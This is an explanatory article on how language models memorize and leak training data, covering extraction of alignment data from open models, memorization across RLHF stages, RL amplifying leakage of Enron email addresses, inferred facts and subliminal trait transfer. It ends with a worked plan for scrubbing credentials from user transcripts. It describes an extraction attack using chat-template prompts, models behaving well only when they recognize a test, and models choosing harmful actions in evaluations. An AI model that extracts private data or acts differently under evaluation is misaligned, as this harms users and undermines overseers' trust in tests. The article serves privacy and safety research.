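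| Proprietary post-training examples | Usually little | Question types, answer formats and the mix of topics |
| Private evaluation questions | The questions and their answers | The types of question, and signs that a test is under way |
| Transcripts or descriptions of AI misbehaviour | User data, credentials, details of unfixed security flaws | Conduct that a model might imitate, and how monitoring works |

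Evaluation questions need protection for both their content and their structure. The *Hubble* experiments showed that even one copy of a test question in the training data can raise a model's score. A model that has learned what the test looks like, even without seeing the questions, could behave well only when it recognizes the test.

Preference labels record which of two answers a person preferred. Much research on their privacy protects only the label and treats the prompt and both answers as public, according to *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (2026). That paper's own method protects the prompt and answers too. Randomized response, a standard way to protect labels, reverses each one with a fixed probability. When the privacy parameter ε is 1, a label keeps its true value 73% of the time. The majority preference is still clear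 across thousands of people, though nobody can be sure that any one label is true.

If one annotator labels 500 pairs of political answers, that person's views will be detectable even if noise is added to each label. *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) therefore protects all of a user's labels together, but it does not protect sensitive text in the prompt, such as a password.

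### Recovering post-training examples from open models

In a chat model's training data, special markers show where the user's and assistant's turns begin. Developers usually introduce these markers only in post-training, so a model learns to associate them with post-training data. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) used this association to recover the data. They gave a model only the opening of a conversation, up to the marker for the user's turn, and let it continue. The model wrote a user's question and then answered it.

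Barbero and colleagues generated a million texts this way from OLMo 2 13B, whose 939,000 fine-tuning examples are public, and looked for the example closest to each text. They compared two measures of closeness. String matching counts the characters that would have to change to turn one text into the other. An embedding model converts each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. With a similarity threshold of 0.9, string matching detected almost no memorization in a sample of 100,000 texts. Embeddings detected far more, even with a stricter threshold of 0.95. The researchers estimate that string matching misses at least nine-tenths of what the model reproduces.

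In one example, the model wrote a problem about Emily, who was 54 inches tall and grew 4 inches more than her brother, who grew 2. In the training data, Emily was 55 inches tall and had a sister. The two versions had an embedding score of 0.95. If this were a patient's record, the wrong height and relative would make it a poor extraction, but in a set of maths problems the two versions are equally valuable.

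A template can be the valuable part of an example. Experts may spend weeks deciding which kinds of problem a model needs, how to word them and how to lay out the reasoning. Someone who has the template can produce thousands of new problems by changing the names and numbers.

To measure that value, Barbero and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo 2 7B once on the original examples and once on a similar number of recovered ones:

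| Test | Original data | Recovered data |
|---|---|---|
| School maths (GSM8K) | 73.8% | 78.5% |
| Harder maths (MATH) | 20.8% | 17.1% |
| Following precise instructions | 66.2% | 50.3% |
| Average of all eight tests | 50.9% | 49.7% |

The recovered data did nearly as well as the original on average, though much worse at teaching the model to follow precise instructions. The result is less striking because the comparison leaves out the model's scores before fine-tuning, so it doesn't show how much either dataset improved them. The researchers also used Gemini 2.5, a stronger model, to filter and process the recovered examples, which may have raised their quality.

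Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers instead of training it to copy them, didn't prevent reproduction either. Open-Reasoner-Zero, which was trained this way on public maths problems, reproduced some of its training questions word for word. The probability of some questions rose from about 10⁻¹¹ before this training to 10⁻⁵ after it, so encoding one of them with the model takes about 20 fewer bits. Some of that reduction probably comes from learning structure, because the model also learned how such questions usually read.

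### Whether similar meaning shows retention

A close match in meaning is weaker evidence of retention than an exact match of the same length, because almost any school maths problem will resemble one of the 939,000 examples. When Barbero and colleagues left out the marker for the user's turn, the average score of the closest match fell only from 0.892 to 0.857, so even text the model wrote outside a conversation was fairly close to some example.

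Emily's problem shows how hard it is to separate structure from content. The two versions share a name and two of three numbers, which is more overlap than general knowledge of maths problems would produce. But Barbero and colleagues also found that models were more likely to reproduce problems that appeared in several versions. If ten training examples describe Emily's growth with different numbers, her story is shared structure and only the numbers are content.

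*Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026) warns that embedding similarity alone can't distinguish a leak caused by training from ordinary resemblance. A mild form of its method for suppressing memorized text reduced the share of Pythia-2.8B's outputs that were exact copies from 53.5% to 24.8%. The share that were similar in meaning but not exact rose from 30.7% to 35.6%. Some of the exact copies had probably become paraphrases, so developers can't rely on exact matching alone either.

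As with phone numbers, a reference would help separate retention from shared structure. A developer could split the post-training examples in half, as Ustaomeroglu and colleagues do, train on one half, and search both halves for matches to the model's output. Suppose 12% of outputs closely match an example in the half used for training and 9% match one in the other half. Shared structure would then explain most of the matches, and retention about three percentage points. Barbero and colleagues' main experiments search only the data the model trained on, so they can't separate the two.

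Small errors shared with the training data are better evidence of memorization than shared meaning. In another case, the model reproduced a worked solution in which 6⁴ had lost its formatting and become 64, just as in the training example. The mathematics would not lead a model to that error, though other pages with the same formatting error might.

The distinction between learning the structure of data and retaining its content may not matter to the data's owner. A model that had learned only the structure of the examples could still write useful new ones, so training a second model on its output would work whether or not the first had retained any of the originals. The experiment with recovered data is therefore strong evidence that the value of the data leaks, but weak evidence that individual examples do.

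### Questions that the training loss left out

Barbero and colleagues also saw models reproduce questions word for word although loss masking had excluded the questions from training. They offer a tentative explanation. A training step that makes the answer more likely changes the probability of the question by roughly

change in log P(question) ≈ learning rate × (gradient for the answer · gradient for the question)

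The product in brackets is positive if changing the weights to make the answer more likely also makes the question more likely. This is plausible when the two share words, as when the answer to Emily's problem repeats her name and height. A simpler possibility is that the model may have seen similar questions in earlier training, which didn't mask them. Masking users' messages therefore doesn't guarantee that a model won't retain what they typed.

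### Memorization at each stage of reward-based training

Developers often train a model on human preferences in three stages. They fine-tune it on good examples, train a separate reward model to predict which answers people prefer, and then use reinforcement learning to raise the scores its answers get from the reward model. *Measuring Memorization in RLHF for Code Completion* (Pappu, Porter and colleagues, 2025) measures what a model retains from each stage.

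The researchers experimented mainly with Gemini Nano-1, which has 1.8 billion parameters, using 6,554 artificial Python programs. In about 1,500 of the programs, they inserted one of 100 invented file paths, most of them resembling personal information, such as a folder under someone's name. They counted an example as memorized if the model completed it with at most 10% of the characters wrong and a control model never trained on the programs did not. They excluded very short completions and those that could be guessed from the prompt.

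The first question was whether reinforcement learning removes what a model retained in fine-tuning. Of 319 memorized lines of code, 43% to 47% were still memorized afterwards. The paper's summary slightly overstates this by saying that most examples remain memorized. For the file paths, the result depended on the strength of a penalty that keeps the model close to its fine-tuned version. With a strong penalty, the model still gave the right path in 54.8% of cases, the same as before reinforcement learning, but with a weak one the rate fell to 12.6%.

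The second question was whether data used to train the reward model reaches the final model:

| Use of the programs | Lines of code memorized | File paths memorized |
|---|---|---|
| Direct fine-tuning | 17.6% | 50% |
| Training the reward model | 0.9% | 0% |
| Direct preference training, Gemma 2B | 18.2% | 0.6% |

A model that knew only the list of 100 paths would pick the right one about 1% of the time, so the 50% rate after direct fine-tuning is clear evidence of retention. Much less passes through a reward model, because the final model never sees the reward model's training examples and gets only a score for its own attempts. In one run with a weak penalty, the final model answered every prompt with "#", the symbol that begins a comment in Python. Comments made up 40% to 50% of the lines in the reward model's data, and all of those lines had positive labels. The final model had apparently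 learned this common pattern from the score without learning any particular program.

Direct preference training skips the reward model and trains on the preferred and rejected answers. Pappu and colleagues conclude that it carries a higher risk than training with a reward model. The difference is large for whole lines of code but only 0.6 percentage points for file paths. The comparison also mixes model families, and the control for Gemma was the model before any of this training, so some of the 18.2% may reflect a learned coding style.

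The third question concerned the prompts used in reinforcement learning. Fewer than 0.5% were memorized after 70 passes, and fewer than 1% in tests with the larger Gemini Pro and other datasets. This fits poorly with the exact copies Open-Reasoner-Zero produced, but Pappu and colleagues measured the share of prompts that a model could complete, while Barbero and colleagues looked for any copies among 100,000 outputs. Popular maths problems may also have been in the earlier training data.

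### Reinforcement learning on unrelated facts

Reinforcement learning can make retained data easier to extract even if the new data contains no personal information. Zhang and Mireshghallah (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data*, trained three chat models on 1,052 factual questions and rewarded correct answers. Before and after, they asked each model for 200 real email addresses from the Enron corpus, leaving out those that followed any of six common naming patterns:

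| Model | Addresses recovered before | Addresses recovered after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1 | 10 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 10 | 27 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 31 | 74 |

The models recovered none of 100 invented addresses, and 82% of the addresses that DeepSeek-V3.1 listed freely were real, the same share as before. Its refusal rate didn't change either, so a developer who checked only refusals and general ability would have missed the effect. Practice at recalling obscure facts most likely also helped the models recall addresses they had already retained.

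The invented addresses are an imperfect control because they combined part of a name with two random digits, which makes them harder to guess than a real address built from a nickname or middle initial. Real addresses that the models had never seen would be a better comparison. Even so, the result gives developers a reason to repeat extraction tests after the last stage of training, not just after the stage that used private data.

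### Passwords that appear only in penalized examples

Developers also train models on examples of what not to do. If a model finds and exploits a security flaw, developers may penalize that transcript, including any password in it. But a model may have to store something about an output to avoid producing it.

In 2023, Fabien Roger tested whether a model could later use a password that it had seen only in penalized examples. Each password was 16 tokens long, with 26 options for each token. Roger first taught Pythia-160M to write random passwords, then used direct preference training to make 2,560 particular passwords less likely, showing each one 60 times. Finally, Roger rewarded the model for writing 95% of these passwords after a special prefix. The other 5% appeared only as penalized examples.

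At the best point in the last phase, the model gave the tokens of those remaining passwords 13% more probability than chance, averaged over eight runs. That is often described as guessing passwords 13% more often, but the figure applies to each token. Chance is 1 in 26, or 3.8%, and the model reached about 4.3%. Over 16 tokens the gains multiply:

1.13¹⁶ ≈ 7

The model was therefore about seven times as likely as chance to produce a whole password. It held 2.8 of the password's 75 bits, so an attacker would still have no realistic chance of guessing it.

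The experiment shows that this kind of leak is possible, but not that it is common. It worked only with some Pythia models, and only when Roger used special prefixes, froze half of the network and kept the untouched passwords below a quarter of the total. Few real training runs would rehearse most of their forbidden passwords in this way. Anyone who can see the model's probabilities may also be able to spot a penalized password because it is unusually unlikely, as can happen with a phone number after unlearning. The developer can avoid both problems by removing the password from the transcript before penalizing the behaviour. This loses nothing, because the lesson doesn't depend on the password.

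### Facts that no training document states

Removing content works less well when the sensitive fact follows from many harmless ones. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on statements of the distance between known cities and places with code names such as "City 50337". Each code stood for one of five large cities, and all the known cities were at least 2,000 kilometres away. No single statement revealed which city a code stood for, such as Paris for City 50337, but the statements together did.

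When the researchers asked for the name of the city, the model answered correctly 56% of the time, compared with 20% for choosing at random among the five. The model could also use the answer, for instance to pick a typical food of the country. It did this without writing out any reasoning or seeing the distances again. In a separate task, models distinguished a coin that landed heads 70% of the time from one that landed heads 80% of the time. Telling these coins apart with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips.

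The identity of the city is structure rather than content, because the model can infer it from what thousands of records have in common. The usual defences therefore don't hide it. Deleting any one distance changes almost nothing, and differential privacy applied to single statements would preserve this pattern like any other. A developer who wants to hide the city's identity has to remove most of the evidence for it.

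Treutlein and colleagues built a dataset for the purpose, with about 5,000 statements for each city, and the models performed poorly on more complex tasks. The team thought 2024 models were unlikely to make such inferences where safety was at stake. But GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on every task they compared, so that judgement may not hold for much stronger models.

Models can also infer facts about their own training. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes earlier work in which models trained only to choose risky options could then describe themselves as risky. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) treats this as the same ability that lets models identify the hidden city. A developer who deletes private test questions from the training data but leaves hundreds of pages discussing the results may still teach a model what the test rewards.

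Models can learn patterns from training data that even a careful reader would not see. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), models trained on another model's faithful paraphrases picked up that model's preference for an animal. Preference for dolphins rose by 19 percentage points when the paraphrased text was unrelated to the animal and by 18 when it contradicted the preference. The evidence is mostly from cases where both models were the same. However, *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) found that preference data chosen for a hidden trait could pass the trait to different models, even though the chosen pairs look unrelated to it.

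### Text about how AI systems behave

Transcripts of AI misbehaviour raise a different problem. Even with every name and password removed, they still describe a way of acting, and a model may learn to act that way. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each, changing only the text about AI. They then gave the models situations with two possible actions and counted how often they chose the harmful one:

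| Text about AI in the training data | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of misbehaving AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The added stories made up about 1% of the data. For each question in the first column, the researchers had generated about 2,800 good stories and 2,800 bad ones about similar situations, so a model could have retained the right choice. They wrote none for the questions in the second column. The good stories improved the results in both columns, which suggests that the model learned a general pattern. The bad stories made a difference only in the first column, which looks more like the model retained particular situations.

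The effect of the good stories lasted through post-training. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on them chose the harmful action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. Surprisingly, the model trained on bad stories also did better than the ordinary one. Descriptions of misbehaviour may make that behaviour easier to target in later training, so deleting them all could be a mistake. Tice and colleagues still see a case for filtering some material, such as detailed accounts of how developers monitor a model's reasoning.

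Choosing between two written options is very different from acting in the world, and later work found the effect fragile. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow a charter instead of maximizing profit. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 decisions in which both motives led to the same choice. When the motives later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the decisions with ones that favoured profit reduced this to 13%.

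In conversation, the two versions of the model recalled and endorsed the charter about equally. The text was still in the weights, but it no longer governed the model's choices. Testing whether a model has retained a description of some conduct is therefore a poor way to predict whether it will behave that way.

Developers also can't always judge such data by reading it. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) note in *Alignment Forecasting* that training on examples with one narrow flaw can make a model misbehave broadly, and that it's often unclear from the examples whether this will happen. They propose having an AI system forecast the effect before training, but say the forecasts aren't yet reliable enough to use for choosing data. For now, a developer who wants to use transcripts of misbehaviour has to train a small trial model and test its behaviour.

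### A decision about user transcripts

Suppose a team has 200,000 conversations between users and its assistant, and 4,000 of them contain a password or access key. The team wants the assistant to get better at helping with code and to warn users who paste in a credential. The assistant must therefore learn what credentials look like, but it has no use for any particular one. The team's options are:

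| Option | Evidence in its favour | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Delete conversations in which software finds a credential | A model can't retain what it never saw | Loses the examples that teach the warning |
| Replace credentials with placeholders | Removes every credential found | The model doesn't learn the format |
| Replace credentials with random values in the same format | Keeps the format, and any retained value is harmless | Misses credentials that the software doesn't recognize |
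| Exclude users' messages from the training loss | Removes the direct pressure to predict them | Models have reproduced masked questions |
| Use the conversations only to train a reward model | 0.9% of code lines memorized, against 17.6% with fine-tuning | The assistant learns less from them |
| Penalize answers that contain credentials | May make the assistant less likely to repeat them | The credentials stay in the training data |
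| Have a language model rewrite the conversations | Could remove details that identify users | May copy a credential or pass on the model's own traits |
| Train with differential privacy, protecting each user | Limits leakage for every prompt | Lower accuracy, and weaker protection for credentials that several users share |

Replacing credentials with random values suits the team's purpose best. A random number generator should produce the values, because language models invent predictable passwords. Each credential should also get the same replacement throughout a conversation, so that the assistant can learn to copy it from the user's message instead of memorizing it.

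The remaining risk comes from credentials that the software misses. If it finds 95% of them, about 200 conversations still contain a real one. As a rough guide, applying Pappu and colleagues' rates for lines of code gives these numbers of memorized credentials:

- about 35 after direct fine-tuning
- about 16 if reinforcement learning follows and 45% of them persist
- about 2 if the team uses the conversations only for the reward model

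The rates come from a small model and artificial programs, so the real numbers could be very different, but the gap between the first and last rates is large enough to guide the choice. The team could fine-tune on conversations that are very unlikely to contain a credential, such as those without code or account details, and use the rest for the reward model. If even two leaked credentials would be unacceptable, it should leave out the riskier conversations or train with differential privacy. It should also ask the affected users to replace any credential that still works, since a cancelled credential does no harm if it leaks.

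Before training, the team can plant 100 invented credentials in the data, in forms that its software tends to miss, and keep 100 similar ones out. After the final stage of reinforcement learning, it can compare how highly the assistant ranks the two groups. If the planted ones rank higher, the assistant has probably retained some real credentials too. If the team plans to publish the weights, it should also test whether the model reveals users' messages, since anyone who downloads it can try to extract them. The team can do this as Barbero and colleagues did, by prompting the model with the opening of an empty conversation, and then search the output for those messages.
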